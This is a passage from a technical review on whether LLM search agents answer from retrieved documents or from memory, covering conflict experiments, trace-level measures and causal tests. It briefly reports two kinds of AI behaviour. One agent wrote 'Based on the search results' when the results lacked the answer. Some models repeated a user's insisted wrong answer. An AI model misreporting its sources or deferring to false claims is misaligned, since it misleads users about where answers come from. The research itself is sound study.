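| Further training after the base model | Answers from memory fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but rose by 20.9 in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 |

Part of the size effect comes from how much the models know. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to prefer over the prompt. Du and colleagues raise the same problem with the memorization ratio, which can be low because the model follows the text or because it never knew the original answer. Most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew the capitals and official languages,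 and the correlation with size was weaker for these facts (0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for languages) than for authors (0.81).

Sometimes a model follows the text only by copying a name from it. When the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London, Pythia-160M answered "London" nearly as often as before, while the rate fell by 42 points in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. A copied "London" depends on the text but isn't evidence-grounded, because the text says that answer is wrong.

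The effect of the false sentence's position varied between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer 92.5% of the time when about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells separated the false sentence from the question, but 40.7% of the time when the biology came first and the false sentence was directly before the question. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, placing biology between the sentence and the question instead reduced the use of the false sentence by up to 38.8 points.

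Filler text on the same subject was more disruptive. When the filler was statements about other countries' capitals, a false sentence usually had the least effect in the middle. With 512 tokens of this filler, Pythia-1.4B followed the false sentence 29.6% of the time when it came at the start and only 7.8% when it came in the middle. Search agents accumulate many passages on similar subjects, so a useful passage from an early turn can also end up in the middle of similar text.

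These prompts differ greatly from an agent's working conditions, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without chat formatting and allowed only ten tokens of output, which left no room for reasoning. But a model can switch from never using its memory to nearly always using it when the question is rewritten as an unfinished sentence, so its reliance on documents isn't fixed and can't be measured with one style of prompt.

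### Several documents at once

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) examined FiD, a question-answering model that reads many retrieved passages together. After training with multiple passages, FiD had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another. The ratio fell as the number of passages rose, and it was higher when the retriever found the correct answer less often. So a model can learn to rely on retrieved text if that text usually contains the correct answer.

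The passages may also contradict each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous questions. The results supported different answers for about 25% of the questions, and those questions had 2.47 different answers on average. Human annotators most often chose the answer that the most results supported, but they also considered how trustworthy the sources were. Only one person annotated each question, and a check by one of the researchers found moderate agreement about which questions involved a conflict.

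When search results are mixed, a model can pick the passage that matches its memory, as in the two-passage test by Xie and colleagues. Sun and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kortukov and colleagues (2024), who tested models with real documents. The models corrected their mistakes more reliably than tests with invented documents had suggested. But if a document mentioned a model's original wrong answer, even in passing, the model was more likely to keep that answer.

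### Can a search agent correct its own mistake?

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model the relevant text, but a search agent has to find it first. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) separates the problem of finding the text from the problem of using it. The study uses BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 multi-step questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people had labelled the documents that contain each answer.

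The researchers first had each model answer closed-book, then put one of its wrong answers back into the conversation as a hint. In the confident version, the model appeared to have already written "The answer is" followed by its mistake. In another version, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Because the hint came from the model's own memory, a model that repeats it may be relying on that memory, deferring to the conversation, or both.

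*Retrieved Evidence or Model Memory* first tests four open models without search, giving them the passages directly. When the passages included the answer and there was no hint, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss correctly answered between 93% and 97% of the questions they had got wrong from memory. A mistaken memory therefore did little harm when the passages contained the answer.

The confident hint hardly affected those three models, which repeated it in at most 3.0% of responses. Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% with no hint to 57.2% with the confident hint and 40.3% with the insistent user. The insistent user also reduced gpt-oss's accuracy, from 94.9% to 82.4%, but gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

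The hint had much more influence when the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Under the confident hint, 81.8% of the definite answers repeated the mistake, compared with 53.2% when the passages came from relevant documents but did not state the answer.

Pagadala and colleagues then ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. Each search returned five results with a title and a short preview, and the agent had to open a page to read more of it. It had up to 20 rounds. The researchers compared four arms, each with and without a wrong hint:

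- In unaided search, they changed nothing.
- In the placement arm, they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. The agent still had to open it.
- In the neutral arm, they gave the agent a passage at the start that did not settle the question.
- In the decisive arm, they gave it a passage at the start that did.

The agent could search freely in every arm. Nemotron ran on 26 questions and Qwen3.5 on 25, once per condition.

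| | Nemotron, no hint / hint | Qwen3.5, no hint / hint |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: a page with the answer appeared in the results | 42% / 31% | 44% / 44% |
| Unaided: the agent opened a decisive source | 19% / 8% | 24% / 32% |
| Page placed first: the agent opened a decisive source | 38% / 46% | 40% / 36% |
| Decisive passage delivered: correct answers | 12 of 26 / 9 of 26 | 23 of 25 / 21 of 25 |

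In more than half of the unaided runs, no page with the answer appeared in any search result. Putting such a page first in the results solved that problem, but the agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Placement raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points. Nemotron's rose by 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 25, so the true effect could be zero.

Delivering the decisive passage removed both obstacles and raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with delivering the neutral passage. In both arms, the agent had a passage in its context and was free to search, so the difference measures the effect of the passage's content. This shows that the decisive passages caused many of the additional correct answers, but not which individual answers were based on the evidence.

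Agents that received the decisive passage rarely seemed to reject it. With the passage, 44 of Qwen3.5's 46 readable answers were correct, as were 21 of Nemotron's 26. Nemotron's main problem was that it often didn't finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 rounds and returned no answer, even though the passage was in its context from the start.

A larger set of runs without these interventions supports the same conclusion. Over 100 questions, the wrong hint raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the 31 runs that ended in the hinted answer, only three had opened the page with the correct one. The agents may have read part of that page in a preview, but in most of these runs they seem to have missed the evidence rather than rejected it. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found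 by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only an estimated 0.5 points.

The intervention runs are too few to give precise rates, and the researchers selected questions for which they had a suitable passage. Scoring errors can also create a false effect. In a separate synthetic test, all 800 responses contained the correct answer, but the scoring software rejected many because they also included a source marker. It counted 154 of 400 responses as correct without a wrong hint and none of 400 with one. When Pagadala and colleagues removed the marker, all 800 responses were scored as correct and the apparent effect of the hint disappeared.

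### Context heads and memory heads

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the point in the network where a model begins to favor either the document or its own memory. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the capitals task, a clear preference for the text's answer or the remembered one appeared only in the second half of the network.

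Attention heads contribute to this preference. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains several heads. At each position in the text, a head weights the tokens so far, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the model's internal state. When the prompt contains the false sentence about Poland, a context head raises the probability of "London" by copying it from the prompt, while a memory head raises the probability of "Warsaw", which the model learned to associate with Poland during training.

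Yu, Merullo and Pavlick identified both context heads and memory heads in 2023. If their roles were stable, amplifying the context heads or suppressing the memory heads could make a model rely on documents. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, which removes or alters the heads that cause a conflict.

However, Fouilhé and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Li, Chen and Tong that a small change in how strongly the prompt contradicts the model's memory can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of "London" relative to "Warsaw" when the prompt contains one false sentence, but subtracts 1 when it contains a longer passage. Doubling the head's output would then push the model toward the document's answer with the first prompt and toward its own memory with the second.

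Li and colleagues also found that changes to individual heads that work alone may not work together, because their effects don't necessarily add up. They proposed a more robust intervention, one of several remedies that act while the model is running. A detector that infers an answer's source from a fixed set of heads could also go wrong, because the same activity might indicate copying in one prompt and recall in another.

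## What does the shift look like turn by turn in a trace?

Tracking attention heads requires access to a model's internal states. A trace, the recorded text of a rollout, is easier to obtain and sometimes includes the probability of every token the agent wrote. The text and the probabilities can both show that an agent has stopped using its documents, sometimes several turns before it answers. Both can also mislead, mostly because the model's memory and the documents often agree.

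### Signs in the text

Suppose an agent has to find the city where an invented painter, Ada Lindqvist, died. If its first block of reasoning states that she died in Malmö, the agent had that answer before it retrieved anything. The answer may still change, so its early appearance doesn't prove where the final one came from. If no early answer appears, that is even weaker evidence of the source, because a model can strongly favour one city and write only that it needs to search.

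The agent's queries often show whether it already has an answer in mind. "Ada Lindqvist place of death" leaves the answer open, while "Ada Lindqvist died Malmö" includes a possible answer and tends to return pages that mention Malmö. If an earlier passage mentioned Malmö, the agent probably took it from there. Otherwise, it came from the model's memory or was a guess.

Liu and colleagues print a trace in which this check suggests that the agent relied on the documents. The agent had to find the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. Its second search returned a page that named the performer, Jane Siberry, and it used its next two searches to look for where she was born. The agent had not written her name before it received that page.

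The clearest sign in the text is reasoning that stays the same after a contradictory result. If a museum page gives Turku and the agent's next block of reasoning still gives Malmö, without mentioning the page, the agent has followed its memory. As in the knowledge-conflict experiments, the two sources give different answers, so the text shows which one the agent used. But when the agent's memory is right, its searches will mostly confirm it, so this sign will rarely appear, even though Guo and colleagues count such rollouts as prior-driven too.

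The agent's own account of its sources is unreliable. In another of Liu and colleagues' traces, the agent was asked which way the Earth orbits the Sun. It retrieved passages about the length and shape of the orbit, but none gave the direction. It still wrote "Based on the search results" and correctly answered "counterclockwise".

### Hits and misses

Liu and colleagues classify each rollout by whether it had a hit (a search result containing the correct answer) and whether its final answer was correct. This gives four types, which they illustrate with real traces.

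| Type | Hit | Correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | Asked who wrote *A Theft*, the agent found a page that named Saul Bellow and gave his name. |
| B | yes | no | Asked the colour of a cue ball, it found a passage that mentioned white cue balls but answered "red". |
| C | no | no | Asked who wrote the screenplay for *Abandoned*, it found pages about other films and named the writer of one of them. |
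| D | no | yes | Asked which way the Earth orbits the Sun, it found nothing about the direction but answered correctly. |

Type B also includes rollouts that find the answer but run out of turns before giving it. In the rollout on *The Speckless Sky*, the last search result mentioned the castle, Casa Loma, just as the agent reached its turn limit.

Like grounded share, the types don't show why an agent answered as it did. The agent in the type A example may already have known who wrote *A Theft*. The two wrong answers very probably came from the retrieved text: a page about a different film named the screenwriter given in one of them, and the passages on billiards mentioned red object balls and a cue ball with red spots. In these four traces, the wrong answers show more dependence on the documents than the correct ones do.

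Liu and colleagues also record the first-hit index, which is the position of the first search whose results contain the correct answer. It separates the searches that led to the answer from those the agent made afterwards. They measured it for a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent at four points in training, using 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks and five rollouts per question.

| Share of the agent's tokens in searches after the first hit | Before training | 300 steps | 600 steps | 900 steps |
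|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (type A) | 26.81% | 26.41% | 29.60% | 32.91% |
| Wrong answer (type B, excluding runs that ran out of turns) | 25.18% | 33.67% | 30.63% | 39.37% |

An agent that has read and accepted an answer has little reason to keep searching, so this growth may mean the agent was paying less attention to its results. But it could have other causes. On a multi-step question, a page can mention Casa Loma before the agent knows which city it is looking for. The agent may also be checking its answer, as in the third search of the fragrance run. The figures are shares of tokens, so longer reasoning around the same number of searches would also raise them. They also include some malformed search calls.

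The first-hit index also leaves out useful pages that don't contain the final answer. The search that identified Jane Siberry was essential, but it wasn't a hit under the formal definition. Liu and colleagues still label it as one in their annotated trace, which shows how awkward the definition is for multi-step questions.

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) found that agents also keep searching unproductively in longer runs. They tested seven agents on three document collections and tracked how many of the retrieved documents were new at each turn. The agents increasingly retrieved pages they had already seen, and eventually stopped finding new relevant ones. In one run, the answer was available at the 8th turn, but the agent didn't give it until the 23rd.

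### Forcing an early answer

To find out when an answer became available, Soudani and colleagues split the rollout into two branches at each turn. One branch continued as usual. In the other, a prompt made the agent either answer immediately or say that it had no candidate answer yet. The forced answers never entered the main rollout, so they couldn't influence later searches.

On BrowseComp-Plus, four of the seven agents nearly reached their final accuracy after several turns and gained little from later turns. A fifth levelled off just as early but tended to stop once it had found the correct answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, improved gradually throughout.

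Forced answers can also help separate memory from evidence. An answer forced before the first search is closed-book, so it provides a baseline. If it is Malmö and every later branch also gives Malmö, the searches may have changed nothing. If the answer changes from Bergen to Malmö just after the model reads a page that names Malmö, the page probably caused the change. The probability of an answer can reveal smaller changes than a single sampled answer can.

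Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, calculate a score for the correct answer after each turn:

score = exp [ (1/L) × Σ log p(answer token j | history, earlier answer tokens) ]

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over all of them. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. To measure the score, the software inserts a stock sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer in the usual answer format.

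The information gain of a turn is the increase in this score since the previous turn. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from an earlier training method, information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO), which rewards turns that make the correct answer more likely. While training an agent with IGPO, they found that successful rollouts had much larger cumulative gains than failed ones. This follows partly from how the measure is defined, because the cumulative gain is the model's current score for the correct answer, and a model that gives the correct answer a high probability usually produces it.

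Most of the gain can come from the first search. In *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 300 rollouts of a 2-billion-parameter agent that searches with text and images. The first search accounted for an average of 51.1% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale and counting both increases and decreases toward the total.

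They also checked how well the direction of the gain predicted the final result:

| | First search | Later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gain, and the final answer was correct | 87.5% | 54.3% |
| Negative gain, and the final answer was wrong | 76.2% | 85.7% |

A positive gain from a later search was therefore only a weak sign of success. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to small fluctuations while the agent verifies an answer. A separate 8-billion-parameter model calculated the scores, so the gains measure how informative the search history was to that model and don't directly measure the agent's beliefs.

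Information gain has a more basic weakness as a sign of evidence use, because Li and colleagues compare the history before and after a whole turn, which includes the agent's own reasoning. Suppose an agent gives Malmö a probability of 0.30, ignores its search results, and then writes that the painter probably died in Malmö. That sentence becomes part of the history and might raise the probability of Malmö to 0.90. The turn would then receive a gain of 0.60 for a lucky guess. If the agent had guessed Bergen instead, the gain would probably have been negative, although the documents had no effect in either case.

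### Evidence-access log-likelihood ratio

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the agent's words fixed and blocking only its access to the results. Their measure, the evidence-access log-likelihood ratio (EALR), starts from a finished rollout. Let h be the text up to and including a query, and E the results of that query. The agent's next action is its next block of reasoning and next query, with tokens y₁, …, y_m.

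1. The software feeds the recorded text through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the action's tokens with the results visible:

   ℓ_visible = Σ log p(y_j | h, E, y₁ … y_{j−1})

2. It repeats the calculation with a mask that prevents the action's tokens from attending to E, in every layer and every attention head. The results remain in the text, so its length and the position of every token stay the same. This gives ℓ_masked.

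3. It divides the difference by the number of tokens:

   EALR = (ℓ_visible − ℓ_masked) / m

The model only scores the same words twice and generates nothing new. If a 50-token action has a log-probability of −20 nats with the results visible and −45 with them masked, the EALR is 25/50, or 0.5 nats per token. On average, each token is about 1.65 times as likely when the model can attend to the results.

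A value near zero means the recorded action was about as likely with the results as without them. A negative value means the results made the action less likely, but the agent took it anyway. This would happen in the earlier example with answers A, B and C if an agent read the document that named B but still sampled A.

EALR is closely related to the KL divergence. An action's total log ratio, before dividing by m, is ℓ_visible − ℓ_masked. If we average this total over actions sampled from the model with the results visible, the expected value is the KL divergence between the model's next-action distributions with and without the results. This doesn't hold for EALR itself, because EALR divides each total by m, which varies with the action's length.

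Because EALR is divided by length, it can also be low when the results strongly affect one decisive word. Suppose they raise the probability of the word "Malmö" from 0.01 to 0.90 and leave the probabilities of the other 49 tokens unchanged. The total log ratio is 4.50 nats, but the EALR is only 0.09. A long quotation from an irrelevant page could score higher.

The mask covers only the latest results, so the model can still read the decisive fact if the agent found it in an earlier turn or has already copied it into its reasoning. If two searches return the same page, the model can still read the first copy. Soudani and colleagues found that repeated pages became more common as runs went on, so EALR may understate how much an agent uses its evidence late in a long run. Guo and colleagues chose this narrow scope because scoring the rest of the rollout would mix in the effects of later results.

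The score also leaves out the final answer, because Guo and colleagues define the action as reasoning and a query, and the last turn contains an answer instead of a query. At most, the score includes the reasoning before that answer. An agent could summarise a page accurately, receive a high EALR, and then give a different answer without changing its score.

A high EALR shows that the search results influenced what the agent wrote, but the agent may still have used them badly. The agent that named the wrong screenwriter probably took his name from the page it had just retrieved, so its reasoning could have scored highly. When Guo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on EALR alone, it relied on irrelevant evidence in 31.7% of rollouts, compared with 12.4% after training on outcomes alone.

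EALR and information gain can therefore differ, even in sign. If the agent writes down a lucky guess, information gain can rise while EALR stays near zero. If the agent accepts a page's wrong claim, EALR can be positive while information gain is negative. Calculating information gain requires the correct answer, whereas calculating EALR requires only the trace and the model that produced it.

### Entropy and margin

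Entropy is easier to measure than either, because the software can calculate it from probabilities the model already produces. But it describes the whole distribution, regardless of which token the agent chose. The margin depends on the chosen token. Liu and colleagues define it as the log-probability of that token minus the log of the average probability of its three strongest competitors. A token with a probability of 0.90, whose competitors have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, has a margin of log(0.90/0.03), or 3.4 nats. The margin can be negative if the agent samples an unlikely token.

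Liu and colleagues measured both quantities in the Search-R1 agent's final turns, which include any reasoning before the answer. They divided entropy by its maximum over the 32 most likely tokens, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Rollout type | Entropy before training | Entropy after 900 steps | Margin before training | Margin after 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hit, correct | 0.204 | 0.139 | 5.35 | 7.44 |
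| B: hit, wrong answer | 0.232 | 0.208 | 4.71 | 5.50 |
| C: no hit, wrong | 0.242 | 0.243 | 4.52 | 4.87 |
| D: no hit, correct | 0.205 | 0.193 | 5.25 | 5.85 |

Before training, the agent was almost equally certain in correct rollouts with and without a hit. After 900 steps, it was more certain when it had a hit. The documents may have made it more confident, or the questions that led to a hit may have been easier. The certainty figures are averages over many tokens and rollouts, so they can't reliably show where a particular answer came from.

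Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *T²PO* that entropy barely distinguishes some very different predictions. Certainty about one token and an even split between two differ by only log 2, or 0.69 nats, which looks small against the maximum of about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. For a search agent, it could be the difference between knowing the answer and guessing between two.

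The result also depends on where in a response one measures entropy. In traces from a simulated shopping task, Wang and colleagues found that entropy rose and then fell within a response. The most uncertain tokens included connecting words and important details such as product names. An average over a whole turn can therefore be a poor measure of how certain the agent was of its answer.

Entropy can even rise because an agent has used its evidence. Suppose it gives Bergen a probability of 0.95, Malmö 0.03 and Turku 0.02, and then retrieves a page that names Malmö. If the probabilities move to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, the entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.78 nats. The page had a large effect but left the agent undecided between its memory and the page, so the high entropy here doesn't mean that the agent ignored the evidence.

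### One trace in three versions

The table below shows these signals together for the invented question about Ada Lindqvist, whose correct answer is Malmö. In all three versions, the first search returns a biography stating that she moved away from Bergen in 1911, and the second returns a museum page stating that she died in Malmö. The agent answers on the third turn. Cells with three numbers give the values before any search, after the biography and after the museum page. Cells with two numbers give one value for each search.

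| | Evidence-grounded | Prior-based, spread-out prior | Prior-based, confident and correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | Searches for a biography | Searches for a biography | States that she died in Malmö and searches for "Lindqvist died Malmö" |
| Second turn | Notes that she left Bergen and searches for where she lived after 1911 | Searches for her place of death | Repeats that she died in Malmö and searches for "Lindqvist obituary Malmö" |
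| Third turn | Answers "Malmö" | Answers "Malmö", which it does in 30% of runs | Answers "Malmö" |
| Probability of Malmö | 0.30, 0.33, 0.94 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03, 1.10, 0.27 | 1.03, 1.03, 1.03 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 |
| Information gain | 0.03, 0.61 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| EALR (nats per token) | 0.15, 0.40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three rollouts are type A, with a first-hit index of 2 and no searches after the hit, so Liu and colleagues' classification can't distinguish them. A reader can identify the agent with the confident prior from its text, because it names Malmö before its first search. The agent with the spread-out prior appears to be doing ordinary research, with no obvious sign in its trace that it is about to guess.

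When the agent answers, entropy distinguishes only the version with the spread-out prior from the other two. Entropy is 1.03 in that version, 0.27 for the agent that used the museum page, and 0.23 for the one that already knew the answer.

The change in entropy between turns distinguishes the evidence-grounded version here, but relying on it would be unsafe. If the agent with the spread-out prior had written down its guess before answering, its entropy would probably have fallen too, without help from the documents. Its information gain would also have risen, while its EALR would have stayed near zero.

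EALR separates the evidence-grounded version from the other two, but it can't distinguish between those two because the agent ignores the search results in both. A reader also needs the entropy or the probability of the answer before the first search to tell them apart.

The confident agent's EALR scores of zero are idealised. In practice, the agent might well write that the museum page confirms Malmö, and those words are more likely when the page is in its context. That would make its EALR positive, even though it would have given the same answer without the page.

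## How can one tell whether a given answer came from the evidence?

A trace alone often can't show whether the agent needed its documents. The most direct way to find out is to change what the agent reads and have it answer again. Such reruns take more computing time than inspecting a finished trace and require control over the search results, so researchers often settle for less demanding checks, most of which show only that the documents support the answer.

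### Changing one fact in the document

The strongest test replaces the fact that answers the question with an invented one. For example, a researcher could edit the museum page to say that Lindqvist died in Tarnholm, a made-up town. An agent that then answers "Tarnholm" must have taken the name from the page, because no model could have learned it in training. Repeating the test with a different made-up town guards against coincidence.

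In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this design to test a method that turns a document into a small set of extra model weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. They needed the test because they couldn't tell from benchmark scores whether the model had used the document. On ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset, the unmodified model had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 35.6 even without the passage, and 57.1 with it.

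For comparison, they also ran the unmodified model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with and without the document in its prompt.

| Result | With the document | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the invented value from the copy it was tested on | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Did so for both copies of a pair | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Gave the value from the other copy | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Answered questions about fictional people and things | 91.4% | 1.3% |
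| Followed a document that contradicted a well-known fact | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| Gave the well-known fact instead | 11.9% | 100.0% |

The model failed on at least one copy in 11.4% of pairs, even with the document in its prompt. One failed swap is therefore weak evidence that an agent answered from memory.

Zhong and colleagues also paired questions with an unrelated passage. Accuracy was 17.1%, close to the closed-book level of 18.4%, but 6.3% of the answers used content from the passage even though it did not support them.

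A search agent complicates the test because it reads several pages and repeats what it finds. A version for agents could run as follows:

1. Find every passage in the rollout that states the answer, under any of its names.
2. Prepare two versions of the search results, each with its own invented value in all of those places.
3. Restart the agent just after the query that first returned such a passage. Its later reasoning, which may repeat the original answer, then drops out.
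4. Make the same substitution in everything that later searches return.
5. Run each version several times, along with the unaltered one, and record whether the agent gives the invented value, the original answer or something else.

If the agent follows the edit in both versions, the page controls its answer. But it might still have given the original answer without any page, because a model can have a fact in memory and still answer from a document that contradicts it.

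An answer that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The agent may have relied on memory, but it may also have found the original value on a page the researcher forgot to edit. Or the edit may have left the passage incoherent, a flaw Xie and colleagues suspected in the earlier substitution experiments. Putting an invented town in an otherwise sensible sentence avoids most of that problem, but the passage is still incoherent if the next paragraph describes the harbour at Malmö.

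The test doesn't suit some questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers. The researcher can't invent a new answer to these and has to reverse the fact that settles the question, and a guess will match the reversed answer about half the time.

In a multi-step question, editing the final fact tests only the final step. For the question about the castle and *The Speckless Sky*, changing the castle's name would show whether the agent took the name from a page, but not whether it had remembered that Jane Siberry was the performer. Replacing her with an invented singer would test that step too, but the researcher would also have to write pages about that singer for the agent to find.

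### Removing a document and running again

Deleting a document takes less work than rewriting it. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this thousands of times. They had a 7-billion-parameter agent answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia. The agent could search up to four times per question and saw up to ten paragraphs per search. For each paragraph, they restored the run to the point where the agent read it, deleted the paragraph, and let the agent continue.

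They compared the new run with the original in three ways: how much worse the final answer was, how much worse the next query was at finding the paragraphs that HotpotQA lists as evidence, and how many extra turns the agent took. They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. A paragraph whose removal changed nothing scores 1.4:

(0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 2)/5 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4

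The divisors come from the ranges of the differences, which were −1 to 1 for the first two and −2 to 3 for the third. A score above 1.4 means that, on balance, removing the paragraph made the run worse.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also measured each paragraph's usefulness in the conventional way. They gave a model the question and that one paragraph, with no search history, and calculated how much better it answered than without the paragraph. The two measures would agree if this static score identified the paragraphs the agent needed, but their rank correlation over 23,322 observations was practically zero (−0.026).

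| | Removal hurt the run | Removal did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph helped on its own | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Paragraph did not help on its own | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The measures can give different results, as one of the questions shows. It asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent's first search returned a paragraph that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The paragraph doesn't answer the question on its own, but the agent needed her name for its next query, which found the party. The researchers call such a paragraph bridge evidence. The opposite also happens. A later paragraph about her party would help a reader who has read nothing else, but removing it changes nothing if the agent has already read that she was a Republican.

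The figure of 35.7% is less surprising than it looks. Only 3.3% of the paragraphs helped on their own, and 36.9% hurt the run when removed. If these two properties were unrelated, we would still expect 96.7% × 36.9%, or about 35.6%, to fall into the bridge category. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out themselves and base their argument on the lack of correlation instead.

But that correlation depends on a weak reader. The model that scored the paragraphs averaged an F1 of 1.7 out of 100 with a paragraph and 1.2 without. The 4-billion-parameter model in Zhong and colleagues' study scored 20.7 on HotpotQA with no documents, though the two studies used different questions. A static score that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with other measures.

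A second comparison uses the search system's own scores instead of the reader. One score is based on matching words, and the other comes from a model that ranks paragraphs. The comparison leaves out the 59% of observations on which the two scores didn't clearly agree. The correlation was again close to zero (−0.016), and 27.2% of the paragraphs fell into the bridge category.

The causal score has a more serious problem. Deleting any paragraph, even an irrelevant one, changes the text the agent reads and can change a close decision. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues always chose the most likely token and kept the hardware fixed, but they describe no control runs without deletions.

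The averages suggest that such accidents matter. On average, removing a paragraph raised the answer's F1 by about 0.02, slightly improved the next query, and added 0.13 turns. The mean causal score was 1.391, just below the point of no effect, so removals that hurt were balanced by others that helped. Some of the deleted paragraphs may have distracted the agent, but without a control nobody can tell how many of the 8,331 bridge paragraphs it needed.

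The evidence on why bridge paragraphs work is also mixed. Names and other entities that distinguished the relevant paragraphs from the rest appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in irrelevant ones, which fits the Lingle example. But entities from bridge paragraphs overall appeared in the next query less often (3.2%) than entities from paragraphs classed as useless (4.5%). The researchers attribute this to the many incidental names in bridge paragraphs, and they consider the link between those paragraphs and the carried-over names unproven.

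Of the three differences, only whether the answer changed matters for identifying the source of a single answer. A paragraph can exceed 1.4 just because removing it made the agent take an extra turn to reach the same answer.

Removal also misses evidence that appears on more than one page. If two pages state that Lindqvist died in Malmö, deleting only one doesn't change the answer, so each page looks useless. The researcher has to delete both and block any others that later searches return. If the agent still answers "Malmö", it didn't need the pages. It may still have read and believed them, but the researcher can only find that out by changing the fact in the pages.

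### Asking without documents

In a closed-book run, the model answers the same question without any documents. This directly measures what the model would say from memory, and it requires no edited pages, so it takes the least work of the tests that compare answers with and without the evidence.

A closed-book test needs several attempts, because a model with a spread-out prior gives different answers each time. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly from memory. One attempt fails 70% of the time, and five attempts all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At the usual 95% level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and thirty with a rate of nearly 10%. A few wrong closed-book answers therefore don't rule out that the model happened to recall the answer in the rollout under study.

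The prompt's wording can matter as much as the number of attempts. In Zhong and colleagues' closed-book runs, an instruction to output only the answer raised the same model's F1 from 2.3 to 20.7 on HotpotQA and from 1.8 to 35.6 on ROPES. Most of this gain comes from the scoring, because F1 penalises long answers even when they contain the right one. A closed-book test should use the agent's answer format, give the model room to reason, and encourage it to guess or abstain exactly as the agent's prompt does.

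Search results can also help a model recall an answer they don't contain. For example, an agent might fail to recall where Lindqvist died in a closed-book run, but succeed after retrieving a page about Swedish painters. The answer then looks as if it came from the page. One way to check is to supply pages on the right subject with the answer removed. Unrelated passages gave the model no such help in Zhong and colleagues' test, but related ones might.

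Similarly, if an agent answers correctly without documents, this shows that it could have answered from memory, but not whether it did so when it had the page.

### Matching strings

Checking whether the search results contain the correct answer requires no rerun, so researchers can do it for every rollout in a large evaluation. The check yields three measures, which Liu and colleagues define as follows:

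- The hit rate is the fraction of rollouts in which at least one search result contained the correct answer.
- Accuracy given a hit is the fraction of those rollouts that ended in a correct answer.
- The grounded share, or the fraction of correct answers that came with a hit, equals the hit rate times accuracy given a hit, divided by overall accuracy.

An invented set of 100 rollouts shows how they fit together.

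| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| No hit | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The hit rate is 45%, accuracy given a hit is 67% (30/45), and overall accuracy is 40%. The grounded share is 75%, because 30 of the 40 correct answers had a hit. An agent with only four correct answers, three of them with a hit, would have the same grounded share, so the figure means little without the hit rate and accuracy.

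A fact-swap test on the 30 rollouts with a hit and a correct answer could considerably lower the number of answers credited to documents. If the agent follows the invented value in 18 of them and keeps the original answer in 12, then at most 18 of the 40 correct answers, or 45%, depended on the retrieved value, compared with 75% under the string check. The number could also rise a little, because some of the ten correct answers without a hit may have come from text that the string check missed.

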